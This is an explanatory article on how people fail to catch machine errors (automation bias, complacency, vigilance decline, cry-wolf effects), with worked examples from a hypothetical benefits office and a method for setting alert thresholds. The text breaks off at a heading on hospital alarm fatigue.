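# Machine errors in automated decisions: how to acknowledge them and keep people alert to them

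## What counts as a machine error and how people respond to one

An automated decision is one that a machine makes, or drafts for a person to approve. Machines now screen benefit claims, read medical scans, answer customers' questions and write software, and in most of this work they are usually right. How much harm a wrong output does depends both on the machine and on whether the people around it stop the error. Psychologists and engineers have studied people who work with machines since the 1940s, first at radar screens and later in control rooms and cockpits.

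A hypothetical benefits office uses a system that decides 10,000 claims each month, and caseworkers look over the decisions before the letters go out. The system gets 2% of the claims wrong, or 200 a month.

The system is meant to pick out the claims that do not qualify. Suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 do not. The system lets 80 of those through, and the office pays people who are not entitled. These errors are called misses. The system also makes 120 false alarms, which are refusals of claims that do qualify. The base rate is how often the thing the system looks for actually occurs, here 10% of claims. It affects the share of refusals that are wrong more than most people expect. The system refuses 1,040 claims, 920 of them rightly, so a system that is wrong on 2% of claims is wrong on more than 11% of its refusals. If only 200 claims in the month failed to qualify, and the system were just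 as accurate on each kind of claim, about two refusals in five would be wrong. For the caseworkers, who are looking for the system's errors, the base rate is one decision in fifty.

These counts don't show a caseworker which 200 decisions are wrong. To find them, she needs an error signal, which is anything that shows a person an output may be wrong, such as an alert, a stated doubt, a failed check or a complaint. If the system reads a birth date as 2091 and a validity check fails, the error is visible. If it misreads a payslip and produces a refusal with a plausible reason, the error is silent. The person refused may complain and expose the error weeks later, but someone the office overpaid has no reason to complain.

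AI errors often take the form of plausible but false outputs instead of obvious failures, according to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), a study of military decision-making. Older automation had the same problem. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) points out that an automatic controller in a chemical plant can compensate for a developing fault so well that the readings look normal until the fault is past controlling. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously".

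### What a person does with a wrong output

Misses and false alarms are the machine's mistakes. Researchers have separate names for the mistakes people make in response. A caseworker who signs a wrongful refusal makes a commission error, because she acts on a wrong output. If the system also flags suspicious documents but misses a forged tenancy agreement, and the caseworker therefore never opens the attachment, she makes an omission error, because she fails to act when the machine doesn't flag a problem. Omission errors may be easier for an office to overlook. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which people blamed harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the outcomes were the same.

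Four more terms describe how people rely on machines, and one caseworker can illustrate them all. In her first weeks with the system, she reads each file, accepts the decisions that are right and overturns those that are wrong. This is appropriate reliance. By the third month, after seeing many correct decisions, she opens one file in ten. If the error rate warrants more checking than that, this is automation complacency. One afternoon she opens a file and finds a payslip that contradicts the income on the decision sheet, but she assumes the system had better information. This is automation bias, the tendency to take a machine's output in place of one's own search for evidence. Then a refusal she signed turns out to be badly wrong. She stops trusting the system and decides every claim by hand, although she gets 5% wrong that way, more than the system does. This is algorithm aversion, which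 means avoiding a machine that performs better than the alternative, especially after seeing it err.

The word "warrants" matters in the definition of complacency, because a caseworker who doesn't check every decision is not necessarily complacent. If a proper check takes ten minutes, checking fifty decisions to find one error takes more than eight hours, even for someone who never misses an error. That may not be worthwhile when the error is a small overpayment, but it probably is when the error is a refusal that leaves a family without rent. Judging whether a caseworker is complacent therefore requires knowing how often the machine errs and how much harm its errors do.

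Kahn and colleagues treat automation bias and aversion as distinct failings, not two ends of one scale. Somebody who over-relies on a machine cannot be avoiding it at the same time, but somebody without automation bias may be using it well rather than avoiding it. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, give an example of each failing. When the automated navigation of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. In paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit. Kahn and colleagues describe a deadly case of rejection, the shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. In their account, the combat system of the USS Vincennes correctly identified a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it. Rejecting one output does not amount to settled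 aversion, but the case shows that more human intervention is not always safer.

Trust that matches the machine's actual reliability, which researchers often describe as the ideal, is necessary but not enough for the benefits office. A caseworker who correctly believes that the system is right 98% of the time, and therefore approves everything, has perfectly matched trust but catches none of the 200 errors. To rely on the system appropriately, she has to tell wrong outputs from right ones case by case, which requires evidence about each claim as well as a sound opinion of the machine.

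### Where these ideas came from

In 1943 the British air force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why its airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. On long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, the operators watched a screen for the blip of a submarine. They were well trained and had good reason to try hard, yet according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a US National Academies chapter, they missed more signals the longer they watched.

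Mackworth reproduced the task in a laboratory. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes how observers watched a pointer like a clock hand move round a plain background and reported the rare occasions when it made a double jump. Over a two-hour watch, their accuracy dropped by about 10% in the first half hour and then declined more slowly. In this tradition, vigilance means sustained readiness to notice a rare signal. Mackworth also tested remedies. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reports that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. A memo asking staff for more care after a missed error may therefore not help.

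Researchers have disagreed since the early 1960s about what exactly declines. An observer may miss a signal because she has become worse at telling it from the background, or because she now wants more evidence before reporting anything. Researchers can separate the two possibilities with signal detection theory, a statistical account of such judgements, by counting false reports as well as correct ones. If both fall, the observer has probably become more reluctant to report. If only correct reports fall, her sensitivity has probably dropped. Klein and Feltmate reviewed 75 years of results and found the case for a loss of sensitivity open to challenge. They also suggest that people on a long watch may simply stop attending to the display for stretches at a time.

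One experiment they review bears directly on the benefits office. Observers saw a row of six disks every two seconds and had to report when one disk was slightly larger than the others. The experimenters varied the share of trials with a larger disk from 2%, which is the office's error rate, to 36%. When larger disks were more common, observers made more correct reports and more false ones, which is consistent with people becoming less willing to report a signal when they expect few. Unlike a radar operator, a caseworker can take her time, and the payslip stays in the file, so the half-hour curve may not apply to her. The effect of rarity seems more likely to carry over, since it concerns what people expect to find.

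Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that designers automate whatever they can in industrial plants and leave the operator an arbitrary collection of tasks, chiefly watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails. She thought people were badly placed to do either. Citing the vigilance studies, she claimed that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. A 10% fall in accuracy supports a weaker version of this claim. She added that operators will not monitor a machine effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long period, and that making them keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

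Taking over is even harder because skills fade without use. A formerly expert operator who has spent years monitoring may be a novice again when the machine fails and the plant is behaving strangely. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her time relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations of operators would lack those skills. She also noted that the company installs the machine because it does the job better than the operator, yet asks the operator to judge whether it is doing the job properly.

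In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley introduced terms that the field still uses. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which leads to poor monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse is neglect of automation that would help. They said it is commonly caused by false alarms, which become more frequent when designers set an alarm without considering the base rate of the condition it detects. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a job without due regard for how people will then perform, so that the human role becomes a by-product. The leftover tasks that Bainbridge described are a fair example of this.

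Researchers had mostly studied complacency and automation bias separately until Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey brought them together in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review that explains both largely by where people direct their attention. Complacency appears when a person has several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention, which shifts to the work that will not get done without it. Automation bias involves similar processes and leads to both omission and commission errors. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency and that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The conclusion about automation bias may be too strong. Kahn and colleagues found West Point cadets less prone to automation bias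 errors than comparable members of the public and suspect that training is the reason, though they concede that their comparison cannot prove it.

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) also applies this vocabulary to a language model that uses a code-scanning program to look for security flaws and may rely too readily on the program's assurances. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), at least 700 million people were using the leading AI systems every week by February 2026, and automation bias persists with these tools. In an experiment with 2,784 participants, people were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort.

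### Why a more reliable machine is harder to check

As a machine makes fewer errors, the person checking it has less reason to expect one in the next file and fewer chances to learn what errors look like. At a 2% error rate, a caseworker who reads 50 decisions a day meets one error a day on average, and on more than a third of her days she meets none (0.98 multiplied by itself 50 times is about 0.36). If the supplier cuts the error rate to 0.2%, she meets no errors on about nine days in ten and sees one about every two weeks.

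The laboratory evidence suggests that both of these matter. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes several studies in which people trained with frequent signals did better in later tests than people trained with rare ones, whether signals in the test were frequent or rare. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of automation bias research in which participants made more errors of this kind with automation that was constantly very accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. They infer that higher accuracy makes automation bias more likely. However, the two conditions also differed in constancy, and people may stay alert to a machine simply because its performance varies. An office whose system is both accurate and steady faces the risk under either explanation. Bainbridge argued in 1983 that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the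 greatest investment in training that person.

A more accurate system can leave claimants better off even if caseworkers catch a smaller share of its errors. Suppose the caseworkers' catch rate, the share of wrong outputs that they reject or correct, is 80% when the system makes 200 errors a month. Then 40 wrong decisions reach claimants. If the better system makes 20 errors a month and the catch rate falls to 20%, only 16 reach them. But the review has almost stopped working, and people have little chance to notice while errors are rare. If a faulty update then pushes the error rate back up to 2%, or 200 errors a month, the same caseworkers let 160 wrong decisions through in the first month.

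## Finding out where people will accept wrong outputs

When caseworkers stop catching errors, the office's routine doesn't reveal it. Letters still go out on time, and the share of correct decisions barely changes because the system gets most claims right regardless of who checks them. To find where wrong outputs are getting through, a manager needs some idea of how over-trust develops and a measure of errors other than overall accuracy. Experimenters have worked on both problems since the early 1990s, first with simulated flights and more recently with physicians using AI.

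### How over-trust forms

Over-trust often begins when a caseworker's attention moves to work that only she can do, such as answering phones and entering new claims. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) gave the first experimental evidence of how this affects performance. Forty volunteers flew a computer simulator for four half-hour sessions. They tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored the system for malfunctions, and they had to notice when the routine missed one. The routine's detection rate either stayed constant, at a low or high level, or switched between the two every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people were substantially worse at noticing missed malfunctions when the detection rate was constant than when it varied.

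When monitoring was their only task, the volunteers noticed failures very efficiently, whether or not the routine's reliability varied. They missed failures when they also had other work to do and the routine's reliability stayed constant. Some of the constant routines were unreliable, which suggests that high accuracy alone does not explain the effect. A caseworker who reviews decisions between phone calls also has other work competing for her attention. Giving her an uninterrupted hour for reviews might help, but Mackworth's radar-style observers had only one task too, and their performance still declined.

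She also sees little benefit from the checks she does make. At a 2% error rate, 98 checks in 100 take ten minutes and change nothing because the decision was right. If she skips a check and signs a wrong decision, she may never hear about it. People who feel answerable for the result seem to check more. Mosier, Skitka and Heers (1998) found that pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to double-check it and less likely to make errors. But when the experimenters tried to create that feeling by imposing accountability, performance did not change significantly.

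Eventually the caseworker starts from the system's answer. She opens a file with a refusal already on the screen and reads the payslip in that light. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which virtually all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message. They had heard beforehand that five other indicators of an engine fire were available, and on a questionnaire afterwards they wrote that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots describing their decisions tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. A caseworker could therefore sincerely say she had checked a payslip she never opened, so asking staff whether they check is weak evidence that they do. Cognitive forcing, which includes making people decide before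 they see the machine's answer, targets this last stage, in which they start from that answer.

### The 1999 flight experiment

Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, worked with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick to measure how much worse people monitor when they have an automated aid. In the experiment, described in Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, eighty students each completed eight short simulated flights with 100 events requiring a response, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half of the students had an aid that announced events and gave instructions for responding. It gave no alert for six events and wrong instructions for six others. The experimenters told these students that the aid was imperfect and that the gauges were always accurate.

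Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it did not flag, compared with 3% for students without it. Students with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong directives, although the gauges or the map on the same screen contradicted them. Only one student followed none of the six wrong directives, and almost a quarter followed all of them.

Aviation Today summarised several explanations from Skitka's group. People choose whatever takes the least effort, they try less hard when they share a task (even with a computer), and they treat the computer as an authority. Skitka's measurements lend some support to the second explanation. Students who agreed more strongly that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more commission errors, with a correlation of 0.66. The correlation doesn't show which came first, since a student who had already stopped checking might agree in order to justify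 it.

On average, the students underestimated the aid's accuracy, judging its directives to be right about 82% of the time when the actual figure was 94%. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) discusses both an overtrust account of automation bias and an account based on mental shortcuts, and this result fits the shortcut account better. People can rely heavily on a machine they think is mediocre, so a staff survey about trust in the system would probably fail to identify them.

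### Physicians and wrong AI advice

Professionals follow wrong advice too. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for classifying findings. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the system credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For moderately experienced radiologists the figures were 81.3% and 24.8%, and for very experienced radiologists 82.3% and 45.5%.

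These gaps probably overstate the damage in ordinary practice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, notes that 12 errors in 40 is far above the error rate of systems in clinical use, and that the readings had no consequences. The comparison is also between wrong suggestions and right ones, rather than between wrong suggestions and none, so part of each gap may come from the help that right suggestions gave.

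A smaller study that Sánchez reviews does include an unaided comparison, and it measures omission errors. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts while the experimenters tracked their eyes. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The test set contained an unusually large number of AI errors, so again the drop may be a different size in a clinic. But the result suggests that people can treat the absence of a flag as a sign that nothing is wrong. In the benefits office, staff might accept a forged tenancy agreement because the system did not mark it as suspicious.

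Training in AI is an obvious remedy, and the 44 physicians in a recent trial in Pakistan had already completed 20 hours of it, covering what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned half to receive recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of participants consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician, which calls the danger a "fluency trap".

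Physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. These scores average all six cases, but the flawed advice contained errors on only three. If it did no harm on the other three, the loss on the affected cases was about 28 points. Flawed advice therefore had a large effect even after 20 hours of training. The trial had no untrained group, as Sánchez points out, so it doesn't show that training is useless.

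*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) found that physicians did little to correct their view of an AI system as they saw patients' outcomes. In the first of two experiments, 105 physicians saw 60 fictitious patients one at a time. An AI had labelled half of the patients highly sensitive to a new drug and half less sensitive. The physicians chose whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether that patient recovered. The labels were meaningless, because 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated ones recovered in both groups.

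The physicians treated 89% of patients labeled "high" and 56% of those labeled "low". They then rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50 for both groups, but they gave it 69.5 for the "high" patients and 51 for the "low" ones. In the second experiment, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug, so it had no effect. The 118 physicians in that experiment treated 78% of the "high" patients and 37% of the "low" ones, and rated the drug's effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2 respectively.

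The physicians' own choices shaped the evidence they saw. In the second experiment, a typical physician treated between 23 and 24 "high" patients, of whom about 16 recovered, and about 11 "low" patients, of whom about 8 recovered. The recovery rates were about the same, but sixteen recoveries look like better support for the drug than eight. To discover that the drug was useless, the physician needed to compare these patients with untreated ones, but left only six or seven "high" patients untreated. Similarly, a benefits office hears from refused claimants who appeal but not from those who give up.

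### An average that hides lost corrections

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 paid raters on 3,957 questions. The questions resembled the work of overseeing AI, such as checking facts, detecting deception and judging whether a planned action is safe. Some raters worked alone. Others saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, a language model made by Anthropic, with a short rationale for each. The researchers hid the model's confidence and shuffled the candidates to discourage raters from taking the first. For each question, they took three raters' most common answer as the human answer.

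Without assistance the human answer was right on 62.5% of questions, and with assistance it was right on 61.7%. Someone who saw only these figures would conclude that the assistance made almost no difference. The picture changes when the questions are split by whether the model, answering by itself, got them right. The percentages that Shi and colleagues give imply roughly these counts:

| | Model wrong | Model right | All questions |
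|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 1,373 | 2,584 | 3,957 |
| Human answer right, no assistance | 504 (36.7%) | 1,969 (76.2%) | 2,473 (62.5%) |
| Human answer right, with assistance | 283 (20.6%) | 2,158 (83.5%) | 2,441 (61.7%) |
| Change | −221 | +189 | −32 |

The assisted raters did better by 7.3 percentage points where the model was right and worse by 16.1 points where it was wrong, so they had become much worse at catching its errors. The two changes almost cancelled out overall because the model was right on about two-thirds of the questions. Offering alternatives did not solve this problem. On a set of questions about deception, when the model's preferred answer was wrong but another candidate on the list was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time.

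In a second kind of assistance, Google's Gemini broke each question into parts and filled in many of the answers for raters to review. Overall accuracy rose from 62.5% to 64.5%, but raters corrected fewer of Gemini's errors, and accuracy on the questions it had got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%.

Shi and colleagues call these comparisons observational. They recruited the raters for each condition separately and have no record of random assignment, so the groups may have differed in other ways. "Model wrong" refers to the answer the model gave when tested alone, which was not always the advice that raters saw. On two of the eight sets of questions, the model could search the web when tested alone but not when it assisted raters. The 16-point drop is therefore only a rough measure of how often people followed bad advice. Still, the two kinds of assistance used different models and produced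 the same pattern, which agrees with the findings of randomised studies such as Qazi's.

The 1999 flight experiment gives a similar result when split the same way. On the 88 events where the aid worked properly, students with it responded correctly to 83.0 on average and students without it to 71.9. Subtracting these from the overall scores shows that, on the 12 events where the aid failed, students with it got 5.6 right and students without it got 11.8. The aid failed rarely enough that it still raised the average total from 83.7 to 88.7.

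Assistance lowers people's average accuracy when the machine's error rate is above *g* / (*g* + *l*), where *g* is their gain in accuracy on items the machine gets right and *l* is their loss on items it gets wrong. For Sonnet's candidate answers, the threshold is 7.3 / (7.3 + 16.1), or 31%, and the model was above it, with wrong answers on 35% of questions. For the flight aid, the threshold was about 20%, and the aid was below it, failing on 12% of events. The formula assumes that people would behave the same way at other error rates, which the 1993 experiment gives some reason to doubt. It also treats every error as equally harmful.

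An average would hide even more at the benefits office. Suppose the caseworkers' catch rate falls by 16 percentage points. The system makes 200 errors a month, so 32 more of them reach claimants. Suppose also that the caseworkers, now more inclined to agree with the system, wrongly overturn 49 fewer of its 9,800 correct decisions, a drop of half a percentage point. The office then gets 17 more decisions right out of 10,000, and its monthly report shows a small improvement in overall accuracy.

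People who score low on items the machine gets wrong may be trusting it too much, but the items may also be harder. In Shi's data, raters with no assistance were right on 76% of the questions the model got right and only 37% of those it got wrong, because questions that are hard for a model are often hard for people. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* reports that clinicians reached 62.5% accuracy when a decision aid suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it did not, and calls this gap characteristic of automation bias. Some of the gap could come from harder cases. To separate the two causes, researchers can test people on the same items without the machine's answer.

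### What raises the risk

Workload has some of the best experimental support, since the 1993 volunteers monitored well until they had other tasks. It is less clear how workload has this effect. In Skitka's experiment, students with the aid did no better at the manual tracking task than students without it, and found the session just as difficult. If they had moved their attention away from the gauges, their other work did not improve. An office should look at its busiest hours first, without assuming that quiet ones are safe.

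How hard an output is to check probably matters too. In a randomised trial with more than 105,000 women in Sweden, AI-supported breast screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard reading. Sánchez suggests that AI has helped in breast screening partly because a radiologist can quickly judge the marked region, whereas checking a diagnosis written in prose takes much the same reasoning as making one. Sánchez presents this as a hypothesis that no trial has tested, but it fits the earlier finding that people correct an AI less often when correcting takes more effort. However, the students in 1999 could have checked each directive with a glance, and they still followed most of the wrong ones. Making checks easy therefore seems worthwhile but is unlikely to be enough.

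Experience gave Dratsch's radiologists some protection. When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced readers gave the right rating more than twice as often as the least experienced, but they were still wrong more than half the time. General professional experience may matter less than practice with the particular judgement. The physicians in Vinas's experiments had on average more than ten years in the profession, but they behaved much like the members of the public who had done an earlier version of the task.

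Training people about automation bias has had mixed results. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* rules it out as a remedy, though Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that it reduced commission errors but not omission errors. They also found that two-person crews made as many of both as people working alone. The training result makes sense if people learn to check what the machine tells them to do, because nothing prompts them to check when the machine gives no alert. An office that has trained its caseworkers should therefore look hardest at the claims the system did not flag.

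Fluent wording is now the most commonly mentioned risk, but the evidence for it is thin. A refusal that cites the right regulation in good English may well be harder to doubt than a bare code. Sánchez calls the concern plausible but found no study that tested it directly. Physicians in Qazi's trial followed fluent errors, but radiologists who saw only a suggested category and students who saw a short directive also followed errors. Explanations and confidence displays can also change how people respond. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a follow-up trial with 72 AI-trained physicians, found that accuracy cues raised scores by 7.6 points.

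"Over-reliance" is therefore a loose description. Alberdi (2009) warns that the term can mislead people about causes and lead them to the wrong remedy, because organisations favour training and new procedures, which do not address every cause. Training about trust, for example, will not help a caseworker who has no time to open attachments.

### When little checking is reasonable

A caseworker may skip checks because she thinks they are rarely worth making, and she is right where errors are rare and minor. A check is worth making when *p* × *d* × *H* is greater than *c*, where *p* is the chance that the output is wrong, *d* is the chance that the check will reveal the error, *H* is the harm that catching it would prevent and *c* is the time and effort checking takes.

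The calculation changes when the office separates refusals from approvals. About one refusal in nine is wrong, so even a caseworker who never misses an error spends nearly an hour and a half on ten-minute checks for each wrong refusal she finds. One approval in 112 is wrong, so finding each of those takes her almost 19 hours. Wrong refusals also tend to do more harm. The objection is therefore a good reason to check approvals lightly, but not to check refusals just as lightly.

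Vinas and colleagues discuss the same objection, that their physicians may have been sensible to defer to the AI's labels. The disease and drug were invented, the physicians knew nothing about how the AI had produced the labels, and doctors learn to follow validated classification systems unless they have strong reasons not to. The objection seems at least partly right for the first experiment. With the numbers of patients that physicians typically treated, the difference in recovery rates between the two labels has a margin of error of about plus or minus 28 percentage points, so a physician who began confident in the labels could reasonably have kept some of that confidence.

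The physicians' ratings in the second experiment are harder to excuse. The same kind of calculation puts the useless drug's plausible effect across all patients within about 23 points of zero, but the physicians' average ratings were 68 and 47. The effort of checking doesn't explain the result either, because the recoveries appeared on the screen without anyone having to look for them. The students in the 1999 study also saved little effort by not looking at their gauges.

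### Locating the risk in one's own system

The following procedure uses decisions that people have already reviewed, so it measures how they behave during their normal work. The benefits office could complete it in a few weeks.

1. **List the points where someone accepts an output.** Include the places where the system says nothing and staff therefore do nothing, such as documents it did not flag. Record the monthly volume at each point, who does the review and how long a proper check takes.

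2. **Draw a random sample from each type of decision separately.** A sample of 260 refusals should contain about 30 wrong ones. The same number of approvals would contain two or three, and finding 30 would take more than 3,000 files. For approvals, the office may do better to start with claims where an error would cost most, as long as it doesn't treat the result as an overall error rate.

3. **Have experienced staff decide the sampled claims afresh.** They should see the evidence but neither the system's answer nor the first caseworker's, since both could become their starting point. Where they disagree with the system, a second person should settle who was right.

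4. **Split the original reviews by whether the system was right.** If the caseworkers had overturned 12 of the 30 wrong refusals, their catch rate was 40%. With only 30 errors, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 25% to 58%, so small differences between teams mean little. The other 230 refusals in the sample give the false rejection rate, the share of correct outputs that caseworkers wrongly overrode. A simple count of overrides can't replace this step. As Sánchez notes, few overrides may mean uncritical acceptance or an accurate system.

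5. **Find out how many errors people would catch without the system's answer.** Mix the 30 wrong refusals with correct ones and give them to caseworkers who have not seen them, with the system's decision removed. If they get 20 of the 30 right, about eight errors got through because reviewers had seen the machine's answer. The other ten are hard for anyone, and call for better evidence or more skill. The two groups of caseworkers should have similar experience and similar time, or the comparison will have the same weakness as Shi's.

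6. **Compare catch rates across working conditions.** Busy and quiet days, new and experienced staff, and short and long files are sensible places to start. A difference here is a lead to follow up with a larger sample.

7. **Rank the points by the harm that gets through.** Multiply the monthly number of uncaught errors by a rough estimate of what each one costs the person affected. At a 40% catch rate, 72 of the 120 wrongful refusals each month reach claimants. If caseworkers catch none of the 80 wrong approvals, more errors get through there, but the refusals may still come first because each one does more harm.

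## Setting alert thresholds so that people keep responding

Once the benefits office knows where wrong decisions get through, it can add alerts that point caseworkers to the files worth reopening. Suppose a separate program scores every decision for signs of error, such as an income figure that doesn't match the payslip, and raises an alert when the score passes a threshold. A lower threshold flags more errors but also more correct decisions, and caseworkers who keep opening files and finding nothing wrong tend to stop looking. The best threshold depends on how caseworkers respond as well as on how well the program detects errors.

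### The arithmetic of a threshold

Signal detection theory, which researchers use to analyse people watching radar screens, also applies to alert programs. It separates a program's sensitivity, meaning how well its scores tell wrong decisions from right ones, from its criterion, the score at which it raises an alert. Improving sensitivity takes a better program or better evidence. A manager can change the criterion in a minute, but a change that reduces misses (wrong decisions that get no alert) will normally increase false alarms (alerts on correct decisions).

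Suppose the office is choosing between two thresholds. The positive predictive value in the table is the share of alerts that point to a real error.

| Per month | Loose threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions flagged, out of 200 | 160 | 120 |
| Correct decisions flagged, out of 9,800 | 980 | 196 |
| Total alerts | 1,140 | 316 |
| Positive predictive value | 14% | 38% |
| Checking time at ten minutes per alert | 190 hours | 53 hours |

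If caseworkers caught every flagged error, the choice of threshold would depend only on whether catching more errors was worth the extra checking. The loose threshold flags 40 more errors and produces 784 more false alarms, about 20 for each extra error. Checking those 20 takes more than three hours, which is worthwhile if the missed error would do more harm than 20 needless checks, as a wrongful refusal probably would.

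Signal detection theory turns this comparison into a general rule. The program should raise an alert when

likelihood ratio > ((1 − *p*) / *p*) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

The likelihood ratio is how many times more common the decision's score is among wrong decisions than among right ones, and *p* is the base rate of errors. The rule comes from comparing expected costs. Without the score, the odds that a decision is wrong are *p* / (1 − *p*), which is 1 to 49 at the office. Multiplying those odds by the likelihood ratio updates them for the score. An alert is worth raising when the updated odds, multiplied by the cost of a miss, exceed the cost of a false alarm. If a miss costs 20 times as much as a false alarm, the likelihood ratio must be above 49/20, or about 2.5.

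Under this rule, the office also shouldn't use one threshold for every claim. Errors are much rarer among approvals than among refusals, so (1 − *p*) / *p* is 111 for approvals and about 7.7 for refusals. Even if both kinds of error did equal harm, an approval would need evidence about 14 times as strong as a refusal would to justify an alert. Since wrongful refusals usually do more harm, the gap should be even wider.

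However, the rule assumes that flagging an error is enough to correct it. If caseworkers catch half of the flagged errors under the loose threshold and 85% under the strict one, the loose threshold leads to 80 corrections and the strict one to 102, with little more than a quarter of the alerts. Both catch rates are invented, and the office would have to measure its own, for example with planted errors. The strict threshold corrects more errors whenever the catch rate under the loose one is less than three-quarters of the catch rate under the strict one.

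### Why people stop responding

Psychologists call the loss of response after repeated false alarms the cry-wolf effect. *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (Getty, Swets and colleagues, 1995) measured how quickly people reacted to warnings with different positive predictive values. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports that responses in that study were mostly quick when at least 39% of the warnings were real and mostly slow when 25% were. The office's two thresholds, at 38% and 14%, fall roughly on either side of that change. People who respond slowly can still catch an error, so this result supports the direction of the assumed catch rates but not their size.

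People may also respond to only some of the alarms. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students responded to roughly the same share of alarms as they expected to be true, which is called probability matching. If caseworkers did this and chose at random which alerts to open, they would open 14% of the alerts under the loose threshold and reach about 22 errors, compared with 38% and about 46 errors under the strict threshold.

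Manzey and colleagues found that apparent probability matching can come partly from averaging people who respond very differently. In their first experiment, 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant, doing mental arithmetic while an alarm system judged the quality of the product. They had no way to verify an alarm. In the groups where half or fewer of the alarms were real, the average response rate stayed fairly close to the share of real alarms. But 16 of the 35 students in those groups ignored more than 90% of alarms, another 16 responded to some, and three responded to all of them. An office where caseworkers open half of their alerts on average might also have some who open nearly all and others who open nearly none, so whether an alert about a claimant was opened would depend on who received the file.

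The students who ignored alarms may have been acting reasonably. They lost the same number of points for ignoring a real alarm as for responding to a false one, so when most alarms were false, ignoring all of them gave the most correct decisions. The groups with fewer real alarms also got more arithmetic done. Telling the students to take alerts seriously would not have changed these incentives.

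Giving people a way to check alarms changed how they responded. In the second experiment, 80 students could open an image that showed for certain whether an alarm was real. Each check took about eight seconds, during which they could not do arithmetic. They checked most alarms even when only 10% were real, and in that group they made the right decision on 98% of them. Checking slowed their arithmetic. Across the groups where half or fewer of the alarms were real, students completed about 61 arithmetic orders on average, compared with 75 in the first experiment. In a third experiment the check took about 14 seconds, and still only three of 60 students ignored more than 80% of alarms. A fourth experiment, which added another task, showed that the benefit depended on workload.

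A caseworker's check takes ten minutes and may not settle the matter, so the office can't expect the same result. But if an alert opened the payslip at the disputed line, the check might take only one minute, which could help as much as a better threshold.

People also respond to an alert program's silence. In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, Meyer distinguishes compliance (acting when an alarm sounds) from reliance (doing nothing when it doesn't). On this account, false alarms mainly reduce compliance and misses mainly reduce reliance. This fits the first chemical plant experiment, in which students kept trusting the system's silence despite many false alarms, as long as the silence was usually right. However, other experiments have found that false alarms reduce both compliance and reliance.

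At the office, more than 99% of unflagged refusals are correct under either threshold, so caseworkers will probably rely on the absence of an alert, as the breast-screening readers relied on the AI's prompts, and stop opening unflagged files. That would leave 40 errors uncorrected under the loose threshold and 80 under the strict one. The strict threshold's total of 102 corrections already excludes any from unflagged files, but an office that chooses this threshold has more reason to keep checking a sample of unflagged refusals.

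### Alarm fatigue in hospitals

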